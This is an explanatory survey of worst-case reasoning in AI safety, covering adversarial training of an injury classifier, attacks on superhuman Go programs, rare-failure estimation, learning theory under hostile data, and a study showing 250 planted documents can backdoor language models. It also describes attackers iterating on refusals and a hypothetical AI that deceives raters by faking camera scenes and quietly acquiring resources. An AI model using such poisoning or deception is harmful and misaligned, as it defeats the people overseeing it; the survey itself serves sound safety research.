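If Z includes every set of activations that a real input could produce, the maximum over Z is at least as high as the maximum over real inputs. A model that is safe throughout Z is therefore safe on every input. But Z also contains activations that no input produces, so training may sacrifice useful abilities to prevent failures that could never happen. The searcher also has to find the maximum over Z. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that one method of this kind, latent adversarial training, can work even when searching through inputs is hard.

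### The injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of adversarial training on language models, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Christiano proposed the project, and Redwood Research carried it out. The system received three sentences from a story and had to add a fourth in which no character was injured. The researchers used injury as a stand-in for catastrophe because people without special training could recognise an injury.

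One language model wrote the sentences. A second, much smaller model with 304 million parameters scored each sentence for injury, and the system discarded any sentence with a score above a threshold. The classifier first trained on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, about 10% of which contained a new injury. It then went through three rounds of attack:

1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
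2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This gave another 12,514 examples, not all of which people judged to be injurious.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This gave 4,904 more.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. They could make the filter extremely cautious with little effect on story quality. When it rejected anything with an estimated injury probability above about 0.18%, it discarded about a quarter of harmless snippets, but raters still preferred the filtered stories to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

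The main result was the average time contractors needed to find a snippet that fooled the classifier (with 95% confidence intervals):

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

The successful attacks also became less blatant. In one snippet that fooled the original classifier, a character said that an injured hand was someone's "only one". In a small sample of successful attacks on the final classifier, the worst example only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

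Random testing showed none of this improvement. Among 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. At that rate, either classifier would miss about 2,000 injuries in 100 million snippets.

Doubling the time attackers need to find a failure is real progress, but far from a guarantee. Ten people attacking for 40 hours each would still find about 920 failures, down from 1,850. The time would have to double about 21 more times before a single success took a century of continuous work, and the study gives no evidence that further rounds would keep doubling it. The times also depend on who is attacking. Using the same tool, members of the research team found more blatant failures, with direct injuries, than the contractors did.

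The models are now old and small, so the exact times are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers expected larger models to do much better but to face the same kind of problem, because those models would still misunderstand some things that people understand.

### Superhuman Go programs

The attacks on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, are strong evidence that even very capable systems can have such failures. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports that the program that beat KataGo loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to blunder, usually by losing a large group of stones that forms a ring. It still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. The trick also works against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts can carry it out without a computer's help.

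The Go program KataGo trained by playing against itself, so its opponent was always trying to win but had the same blind spots. Those blind spots remained even though Go should have been an easy game in which to resist attack. KataGo is far better than any human, its opponent can make only a limited set of moves, and playing well and resisting attack are the same goal.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The researchers themselves put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and they also trained a Go program with a different type of neural network. The first two defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on, but new attackers succeeded against all three. Results for the first two include these:

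| Defended program | Search steps per move | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The attacker that won 81% of its games was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which a human beginner can learn to defend against after a short explanation. The defended programs had been trained on many examples of it without learning the general idea. Christiano described this weakness of adversarial training, and it appeared here even though the designers knew exactly which type of failure to remove.

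The defences did help. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports that new attacks on the two adversarially trained programs needed more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. Against the December 2023 version, the attacker that won 65% of games at 4,096 search steps won only 27% at 65,536. But one attacker learned to exploit the nine-round program at a low level of search sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit KataGo.

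Directed searches give little evidence of how often KataGo blunders this way in ordinary games, so an owner who only wants a strong practice partner could reasonably ignore the problem, but someone who bets money on KataGo against strangers could not.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A middle option between waiting for failures and trying to remove them all is to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in a sample. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* motivates this approach by noting that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly, so methods that rely on finding failing inputs can miss some.

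Wu and Hilton, at the same organisation, tested several methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when a model produced a particular next token (a word or part of a word) after random text of a certain kind, such as a string of Spanish words. They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be useful.

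Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the search, as Uesato and colleagues did with their simulated figures. If the search makes every failing input 100,000 times as likely as normal, and 100 of 1,000 trials then fail, the estimated probability is

(100 / 1,000) × (1 / 100,000) = one in a million

The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of failure without finding a failing input. Suppose the model produces the token only when two internal quantities are both unusually high, and each is that high in one run in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, each will be high about six or seven times, but probably never both at once. If the two are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a one in 100 million chance that both are high. Wu and Hilton did something similar by splitting the activations into two parts and pairing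 each first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how close the two parts are to being independent.

Importance sampling was more accurate in their tests, and both approaches beat random sampling. But activation extrapolation could work where a search is hopeless. For example, suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 2^256 possible outputs. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate that each output has about a one in 2^256 chance.

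A developer could also train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from failing inputs. Using activation extrapolation instead would be a new kind of training, and it might reduce failures that no search had found.

In principle, a good enough estimate of the probability of failure could even show whether a system fails in the worst case. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deceptive alignment with a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. If the least likely input has probability ε and the total probability of failure is below ε, no failing input exists. But for Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte system, ε can be at most about one in 10²⁴⁰⁰, and existing methods are nowhere near that precise.

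### What the 2026 work adds

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison on the same small models. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Without that adjustment, the methods that search for inputs often found none that produced the rarest tokens, and so estimated their probability as zero. The artificial-combination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

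Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event might be split into three stages, each with a chance of one in 1,000, and a few thousand samples per stage may then be enough. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method was generally more accurate than the one that overestimates, but the latter did better when underestimates counted for much more. An auditor worried about catastrophe might therefore prefer the method that overestimates, because overestimating the risk is the safer error.

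*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies whole answers rather than single tokens. It estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer to a particular query by altering the model's activations to make such answers more common, sampling from the altered model, and reweighting the results. The Alignment Research Center has tried to avoid sampling altogether. Its method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average output with less computation than sampling requires, but only for wide networks with random parameters. Trained networks have structure that such a calculation might miss.

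*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that methods for making failures common can also be dangerous to use on agents that act in the world. Its method instead trains agents so that their results on a small set of tasks are enough to forecast their worst result on a larger set.

### Forecasts and deliberate search

Jones and colleagues, who introduced that forecasting approach, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. By measuring these small probabilities, a developer can see risk building up before any test fails.

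Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log p(n) tends to fall by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose p(100) is 0.01% and p(1,000) is 0.1%. With natural logarithms, −log p has then fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives

p(10,000) ≈ 0.56%, and p(100,000) ≈ 2.1%

The researchers fitted the trend to the ten riskiest queries in each test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The researchers' forecasts are useful for deciding whether a risk needs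 attention, though a tenfold error could change a close decision.

All of this assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Deliberate misuse can still satisfy this assumption. The misuse tests were attempts to get instructions for making dangerous substances, so a forecast for 100,000 queries already covers someone who sends 100,000 attempts of the same kind and keeps the best answer. The n-fold bound describes this situation.

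The assumption fails when attackers learn from the model's answers. An attacker who notices that one phrasing gets a slightly less firm refusal can try variations on it, using each response to guide the next attempt. Once a query works, the attacker can reuse it and publish it. If that query had a probability of one in a billion under the test distribution, the forecast may have been correct for that distribution, but the failure rate among people who copy the query could be close to 100%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, but they tested only adversaries who don't adapt.

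Searching for failures in advance covers some of these cases, but it can also go wrong. An optimiser may find inputs so strange that no user would send them, or miss a failure because it searched for the wrong type of attack. Jones and colleagues also suggest recalculating forecasts from live traffic after release. This would catch a gradual change in what users send, but it would come too late if the first successful attack did the damage.

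## Random noise, hostile data and the models between them

A forecast based on random queries fails once attackers choose the queries, and a learning algorithm can fail in the same way if an adversary chooses its data. Learning theorists have worked out how much more data the algorithm then needs, and when no amount is enough. Both depend on what the adversary is allowed to choose.

### Random errors in labels

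Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers from visible traits such as hairstyle and nervousness. During training, staff search every traveller and label each one as a smuggler or not. Some labels are wrong because a search misses a hidden stash or someone has slipped contraband into an innocent person's bag. In random classification noise, each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others. Angluin and Laird proved that the official can still find a rule of any desired accuracy if η is below one half and the correct rule is among a finite set of candidates.

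A rule disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. Therefore

disagreement rate = (1 − η) × error + η × (1 − error) = η + (1 − 2η) × error

With 40% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a rule with a 5% error rate disagrees with 41%. Better rules still disagree less, so the official can choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. But the difference between these two rules has shrunk from 5 percentage points to 1, and detecting a difference one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many examples. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a sufficient number of examples:

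m ≥ 2 × ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε² × (1 − 2η)²)

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the target error and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For a million rules, with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 14,000 examples when noise is negligible and 350,000 when it is 40%.

Both figures are higher than necessary. With perfect labels, the official can discard any rule that makes a single mistake, so about 340 examples are enough. Laird showed that the number needed with noise also grows as 1/ε, not 1/ε². Learning is therefore still possible at 40% noise, though a standard calculation of this kind gives about 16,600 examples, roughly 50 times as many as with perfect labels.

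The official doesn't need to know the noise rate in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate among the rules estimates it. Computation can be a bigger obstacle. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general, even for some simple kinds of rule, though they found an efficient method for one important class.

All of this depends on errors being spread evenly. Suppose every traveller of a certain type is a smuggler, this type makes up 10% of traffic, and 60% of its labels are wrong while all others are right. Only 6% of all labels are wrong, so the correct rule disagrees with 6% of them. But a rule that lets this type through disagrees with only 4%, so the official will learn the wrong rule no matter how many travellers the staff search. People who rate a chat assistant's answers could unintentionally produce the same pattern if most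 of them shared a misconception about one subject.

Massart noise falls between these cases. The probability of a wrong label can vary from one example to another but is always below one half, so the correct rule still disagrees with the fewest labels on average.

### Hostile examples

Suppose an adversary replaces the random process. For each example, with probability η, the adversary may choose the label, knowing all the earlier examples. Diochnos shows that the official needs no more data against this adversary than with random noise. The adversary can't choose which labels it controls, and every label it leaves correct helps the official.

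In the malicious noise model, the adversary can replace the whole example, traveller and label together. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), gave the adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the correct rule and the learner's internal state. They proved that, for almost any kind of rule, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the rate of malicious examples reaches ε/(1 + ε).

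The proof needs only two candidate rules. Suppose they agree about 95% of travellers and disagree about the 5% who carry musical instruments. Whenever the adversary gets a chance, it inserts a musician with the wrong label. The official then sees

musicians with the correct label: (1 − η) × 5%

musicians with the wrong label: η

These are equal when η = 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. The data then look exactly the same whichever rule is correct, so more examples or faster computers can't help. The official can't exclude a rule that is wrong about musicians, which has a 5% error rate. If the same share of labels had been wrong at random, the official would have needed only about 22% more data, by the formula above.

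An adversary who can choose which labels to flip needs even fewer errors. Flipping half of the musicians' labels, or 2.5% of all labels, makes the two rules indistinguishable, because each flip removes a correct label and adds a false one. Diochnos classes this as poisoning rather than noise because the adversary has a budget and picks its targets.

| Kind of corruption | What chance decides | What the adversary decides | Rate at which an error below 5% cannot be guaranteed |
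|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Which labels are wrong | Nothing | 50% |
| Malicious classification noise | Which labels the adversary may change | Whether to change them | 50% |
| Malicious noise | Which examples the adversary may replace | The traveller and the label | 4.8% |
| Targeted label flips | Nothing | Which labels to flip | 2.5% |

The second row has a hostile adversary and the same limit as the first, so hostility matters only when the adversary can concentrate false evidence where the candidate rules disagree. Kearns and Li chose the worst-case model because they saw no good reason to expect real errors to be well behaved. They did not assume that the errors were hostile, and mention faulty teachers and communication equipment that malfunctions in bursts as possible sources.

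The 4.8% limit is a worst case over travellers as well as over errors, so an official who knew more about the traffic might do better. It also assumes that the rule always gives the same answer about the same traveller. An official who tosses a coin for each musician is wrong about only half of them, an error of 2.5%. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, randomised rules can raise the tolerable rate towards 2ε/(1 + 2ε) for some problems, or about 9.1% for a 5% target. Getting the full benefit used to require more examples than there are possible inputs, but *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) shows how to get it with a manageable number. Randomising halves the minimum error that the adversary can force, but more data can't reduce it further.

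Learning is also expensive just below the limit. If the malicious rate is Δ below ε/(1 + ε), *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number of examples must be at least of the order of

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

where d measures how rich the set of candidate rules is. For a 5% target, the first term is 50,000 when Δ is 0.1 percentage points and 5 million when it is 0.01. At a quarter of the target error or less, which here means 1.25%, Kearns and Li showed that simply choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements works, given enough examples.

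### An adversary who chooses the questions

Data can be hostile even when every label is correct. Suppose an exam has a hidden pass mark between 0 and 1. A learner sees one score at a time, predicts whether it is a pass, and then learns the correct label.

If the scores are random, this is easy. The learner keeps track of the highest fail and the lowest pass so far, and guesses that the pass mark is halfway between them. The gap shrinks quickly, and few new scores fall inside it. With uniformly distributed scores and a pass mark near the middle, the learner averages only about seven mistakes in the first million predictions.

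An adversary can instead ask about 0.5 and declare the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it is. If the learner says "pass", the pass mark must be above 0.5, and the adversary asks about 0.75 next. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) describes this as a binary search that halves the learner's uncertainty each time but never eliminates it. After 20 questions, the learner has made 20 mistakes and the possible pass marks lie within about a millionth of the scale, but all the answers are still consistent with some pass mark.

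Learning theory has a separate measure of difficulty for each case. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for pass marks, because a single score can be a pass or a fail, but no pass mark makes the lower of two scores a pass and the higher a fail. A finite VC dimension makes learning from random examples possible.

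The Littlestone dimension also counts questions that the rules can answer in every possible way, but each question may depend on the earlier answers. The questions form a tree in which the answers along each path must match some rule, and the dimension is the greatest depth such a tree can have. For pass marks, the tree can have 0.5 at the root, 0.25 and 0.75 below it, and so on. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) uses this tree to show that the Littlestone dimension of pass marks is infinite, since any interval has a midpoint. Littlestone proved that the lowest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee equals this dimension, as *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) recounts.

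The infinity comes from allowing unlimited precision. If there are only 100 possible pass marks, a learner that always sides with the majority of those not yet ruled out makes at most six mistakes. With 2⁶⁴, it makes at most 64. For a single number on a computer, the worst case is therefore much less severe than in the theorem, though the limit on mistakes can be far higher for rules that combine many numbers.

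A learner may make only finitely many mistakes even when the dimension is infinite. If the pass mark can be any whole number, an adversary can force as many mistakes as it likes by starting with a high enough score. But the learner can predict "fail" until it sees its first pass, after which only finitely many pass marks remain possible. It will then make a finite number of mistakes in total, though nobody can say in advance how many. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) distinguishes this case, in which there are trees of every finite depth but no infinite tree, from the case where an infinite tree exists.

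Some problems are easy even against an adversary. If a learner must work out which users are on a secret list of at most ten names, it can predict "not on the list" for each user until told otherwise, and will make at most ten mistakes. A fixed limit like this exists only for classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, and Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, consider most of those classes somewhat contrived.

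### Smoothed analysis

The adversary in the exam example must place each question in a smaller interval than the last. Smoothed analysis limits this precision. Spielman and Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems with linear constraints, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some inputs. These inputs are so unusual that a slight random change to them removes the difficulty.

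In the version used for learning, the adversary picks a distribution for each question, and the question is drawn at random from it. The adversary's selection strength, relative to a uniform draw, is at most 1/σ. If σ is 0.01, the adversary can make any set of scores at most 100 times as likely as it would be under a uniform draw. Once the possible pass marks span at most a millionth of the scale, each question has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling among them.

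The adversary may still adapt to everything that has happened so far, but *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) showed that this gives it little extra power. For σ = 0.01, one can draw 2,000 uniform scores in each round and accept each with a probability proportional to how much the adversary favours it. Each score has a 1% chance of being accepted, so all 2,000 are rejected only about once in 500 million rounds. The first accepted score has exactly the distribution the adversary wanted. The adversary's question is therefore almost always already in a larger random sample, and the VC dimension limits how badly such a sample can mislead a learner.

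Theorists measure the result by regret, which is the learner's number of mistakes minus the number made by the best single rule in hindsight. Over T rounds, with VC dimension d, the best achievable regret grows roughly as follows, leaving out constants and some logarithms:

random questions: √(T × d)

smoothed adversary: √(T × d × ln(1/σ))

unrestricted adversary: √(T × Littlestone dimension)

For pass marks, d is 1. Over a million rounds, the first expression gives 1,000, and the second gives about 2,100 when σ is 0.01. The second rises only to about 4,600 even if the adversary can make a region a billion times as likely as it would be by chance. The third expression is infinite, so the unrestricted adversary can force mistakes on a fixed fraction of rounds.

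Blanchard and Kpotufe ask more generally which restrictions on an adversary make learning possible. The answer depends on whether the adversary can keep putting substantial probability on points where the remaining rules disagree. For example, an adversary that can only switch among ten fixed distributions can't do this, because none of them gives any region more than ten times its average probability under the ten. For linear classifiers, they also found a single algorithm that succeeds whenever success is possible and doesn't need the restriction as input.

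In general, though, knowing the base distribution helps. In *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, Liu and Roy (2026) study learners that state probabilities and are penalized heavily for confident mistakes. They prove that, for some classes of rules, the problem is harder when the base distribution is unknown.

Smoothing is a reasonable assumption when a sensor adds noise to whatever an adversary presents. It is much less reasonable for a chatbot, whose users can type and reuse exactly the prompt they want.

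### Bandits

In the exam example, the learner sees the correct answer whatever it predicts. In a bandit problem, it chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. A news site that shows each visitor one of two headlines cannot observe whether that visitor would have clicked on the other. Regret here is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best single option.

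In the stochastic version, each option has a fixed average reward. Suppose 40% of visitors click on one headline and 30% on the other. The site can use the data so far to calculate a plausible upper limit for each click rate, and show the headline with the higher limit. It then tries the worse headline less and less often, and its regret grows logarithmically with the number of visitors.

In the adversarial version, the rewards can follow any pattern. If the site chooses by a fixed formula, an adversary that knows the formula can predict which headline the site will show each visitor, make that one fail and make the other succeed. The site then gets no clicks from T visitors, while showing the better headline to all of them would have got at least T/2.

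The remedy is to choose headlines at random, giving higher probabilities to those that have done well. When a headline gets a click, the algorithm divides the reward by the probability it had of showing that headline, which corrects for showing some headlines less often than others. With K headlines and T rounds, the best such methods keep expected regret to the order of √(K × T), even if an adversary who fully knows the algorithm sets the rewards in advance.

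| Visitors | Stochastic rate, ln(T)/gap | Adversarial rate, √(K × T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 138 | 1,414 |
| 100 million | 184 | 14,142 |

These figures leave out constants, but they show why a site would not want to assume an adversary unnecessarily. In 2012, Bubeck and Slivkins presented an algorithm that achieves nearly the best rate with or without an adversary, and does not need to be told which case applies. Zimmert and Seldin later found a simpler algorithm that matches both rates up to constant factors. After t visitors, if a headline trails the leader by an estimated D clicks, their algorithm shows it with a probability roughly proportional to t/D². When one headline is steadily better, D grows in proportion to t, so this probability falls as 1/t and the total loss grows only logarithmically. If the trailing headline starts to catch up, D shrinks and the algorithm soon shows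 it more often.

Protecting against the worst case therefore sacrifices very little here, but only because each choice can lose at most one click and the algorithm can always try again. Regret is also calculated with the sequence of rewards held fixed. If a rival site reacts to each headline, regret does not account for how the rival would have reacted to different headlines.

### Reusing a test set

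Developers can mislead themselves in a related way by repeatedly checking their models on the same test set. Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples in two classes. If a developer fixes 1,001 models in advance, the uniform convergence bound gives 95% confidence that every model's test score is within 2.3 percentage points of its true accuracy.

Now suppose the developer submits 1,000 models that guess at random. About half score slightly above 50% by luck. The developer reverses the answers of the others, so that they all score above 50%, and submits a final model that takes their majority vote. This model scores about 60% on the test, although its true accuracy is still 50%. With 10,000 random models, the vote would score about 79%. The earlier scores contain some information about the labels of these particular examples, and the vote combines it.

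Adaptive data analysis is the study of how to prevent this. Adding a little noise to the reported scores helps because it obscures some of the chance variation in them. But in 2014 Hardt and Ullman proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient procedure can accurately answer many more than n³ questions about n examples if the analyst chooses the questions adversarially. Steinke and Ullman soon lowered this limit to about n². In these proofs, the analyst asks questions whose answers gradually reveal which examples are in the dataset, then asks one that is true of those examples and false of most others.

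Few researchers work like this. In 2019, Zrnic and Hardt proposed models of "natural analysts", who are neither hostile nor completely indifferent to earlier results. One kind gradually forgets old answers, and another gives most weight to its first impressions. Their guarantees fall between those for questions fixed in advance and those for a worst-case analyst, depending on how strong these habits are. In the voting example, a developer who remembered only the last 20 scores would reach about 51.4% instead of 60%. Zrnic and Hardt also showed that gradient descent behaves like a natural analyst in some settings.

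The evidence from practice favours the milder models. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, ranks entrants on one part of the test data during a competition and another at the end. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. The same year, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a long-used collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and their advantage was, if anything, larger. If the progress had come from exploiting the old test, the advantage should have shrunk. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder.

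The people in these studies saw only scores, but language models can be trained on the test questions themselves, because benchmarks and their answers end up on web pages in the training data. This contamination can inflate scores far more than reusing a test set does, since a model can memorise answers even if nobody selects that model for its score. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while many of the strongest models did about as well. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to show larger drops. A high score on a public benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than the Kaggle and ImageNet results suggest, even if nobody is cheating.

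### A few hundred chosen documents

Outsiders can also deliberately plant training data in web text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much an attacker would need to plant. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the training data they planted documents meant to create a backdoor, which would make a model produce gibberish only when a prompt contained a particular trigger.

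Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered instead. A hundred were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The number also mattered more than the percentage when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests.

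If random errors had garbled 250 documents among many millions, the errors would have had little in common, and the clean text would have outweighed them. The planted documents all linked the same trigger to the same response, and almost nothing in the clean text contradicted that link. The musicians example works the same way on a much smaller scale.

A share of 0.00016% is consistent with the 4.8% limit for malicious noise, because that limit was for a target error of 5%. By the same formula, a malicious rate of 0.00016% is enough to prevent a learner from guaranteeing an error below about 0.00016%. A backdoor can stay within that error rate because almost no ordinary prompt contains the trigger. The model can therefore pass a test on millions of ordinary prompts, yet fail nearly every time for the person who planted the documents and knows the trigger.

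The experiment was limited to a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, so the results don't show how many would survive a company's filters. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had introduced it. The study is good evidence that a small percentage of hostile data doesn't by itself make a model safe, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough to plant a more harmful behaviour in a much larger model.

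## When a worst-case assumption is warranted

The 250 planted documents are a good reason to expect the worst from anyone who can publish text that a model will train on, but a much weaker reason to expect it from ordinary typing errors in the same text. People say "assume the worst" in both cases, and in several others that have nothing to do with attackers. In his 2021 post, Shlegeris separates six reasons for assuming the worst, and different evidence would count against each.

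### Six reasons

The first reason to assume the worst case is that something is optimising against you. Suppose ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposals for hidden tricks. Shlegeris expects the AI to find a trick they miss, even if harmful proposals are a tiny share of all possible ones, because the AI chooses what to propose. He accepts the rebuttal that there is no adversarial selection, or that the harmful proposals don't exist or are too hard for the AI to find.

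If the reason is instead that most of the candidates are bad, people should argue about what share of them are bad. He thinks this is the argument that applies to gradient descent, where half as many bad models would mean half the risk.

Many small risks can also add up. A commenter on the post had worked at a mortgage start-up that depended on a dozen outside services, each of which worked at least 95% of the time. If each works exactly 95% of the time and they fail independently, all twelve work at once only

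0.95^12 ≈ 54%

of the time. Nobody needs to attack the company for its product to be down for nearly half the day. Similarly, if 100 unrelated mishaps each have a 0.5% chance of ruining a project, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will. Preventing half of them lowers this to 22%. If an adversary could pick any of the 100, preventing half would achieve almost nothing.

Shlegeris's example of a small risk was a terrorist joining a team of labellers. Another commenter listed more likely events with the same effect, including a disgruntled employee, a software bug and an intern's mistake. A routine check on changes to the data would help with all of these, so it may be worth having even if no single scenario would justify it.

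Ryan Greenblatt suggested a further reason: people's plans tend to be too optimistic. This justifies a correction that matches the size of past errors. If a company's past projects took twice as long as planned, it should double its next estimate, but it has no reason to assume that the project will never finish. Forecasters don't need this correction if their past estimates were accurate or if they have already made it.

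Another reason is that effort may matter most in cases that are worse than expected. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, so a given amount of progress multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If a project multiplies the odds of success by five, it raises a 50% chance to 83%, but a 99% chance only to 99.8%. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect.

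By the same argument, someone who expects failure should instead look for scenarios that are better than they expect. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to Yudkowsky's security dialogue, an investor asks a security professional to help a company whose odds of failure are a million to one. The professional replies that good advice might improve them to 200,000 to one, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance of success. The same help would be much better used on a project that starts with a 15% chance of success.

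Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commented that the best level of risk to work on also depends on what everyone else is working on. If many people are preparing for a 50% risk of disaster and nobody is preparing for a 90% risk, a newcomer may do more good by preparing for 90%. He added that the problem may be more tractable when the risk is only 10%, and that many ideas and skills are useful at any level of risk. These are good objections to choosing scenarios by the curve alone, but they don't affect whether something is optimising against you.

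The remaining reason to assume the worst case is to find a solution general enough to work whatever the facts turn out to be. Mary Phuong proposed dividing all such reasons into those about when to believe that things will go badly and those about when to direct effort at the cases in which they do.

| Reason for assuming the worst | What it concerns | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | What will happen | Nothing gains from the failure, or the selector can't reach it |
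| Most candidates are bad | What will happen | Evidence that most candidates are good |
| People are too optimistic | What will happen | A record of accurate forecasts |
| Many small risks add up | Both | The total is small, or prevention costs more than it saves |
| Effort matters most in worse cases | Where to direct effort | Other people already cover those cases, or the risk is already above half |
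| You want a general solution | Where to direct effort | The pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible |

It's fair to criticize a forecast for being far-fetched, but that criticism doesn't apply to a scenario chosen to test an idea. It's also a mistake to treat such a test as evidence that the scenario will happen.

### Worst-case reasoning as a research method

Shlegeris compares this use of the worst case to cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. Most people's messages don't attract that much attention, but a method that works against such an eavesdropper also works against a weaker one. If no method had worked, the cryptographers would have learned that private communication requires keeping eavesdroppers away from the messages.

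In 2021 Christiano described a similar approach to AI alignment. He wants a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in "egregious misalignment". He uses that term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between inventing methods and inventing stories about how they fail.

One of the methods trains an AI to predict what its cameras will record after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans that lead to highly rated ones. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters. It finds a plan that quietly acquires resources and uses them to show the cameras a convincing fake scene, which looks better than anything that could really happen. Christiano doesn't know whether or when an AI would do this, but he sees nothing in the story that contradicts what he knows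 about the world. That is enough for him to reject the method and look for another.

He thinks this may be easier than studying how methods behave in practice. Inventing one failure story usually takes less time than measuring a method's typical behaviour, and simple, extreme cases are easier to reason about. A method that survived this search for failures would also have a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can experiment on yet. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method that appears to work.

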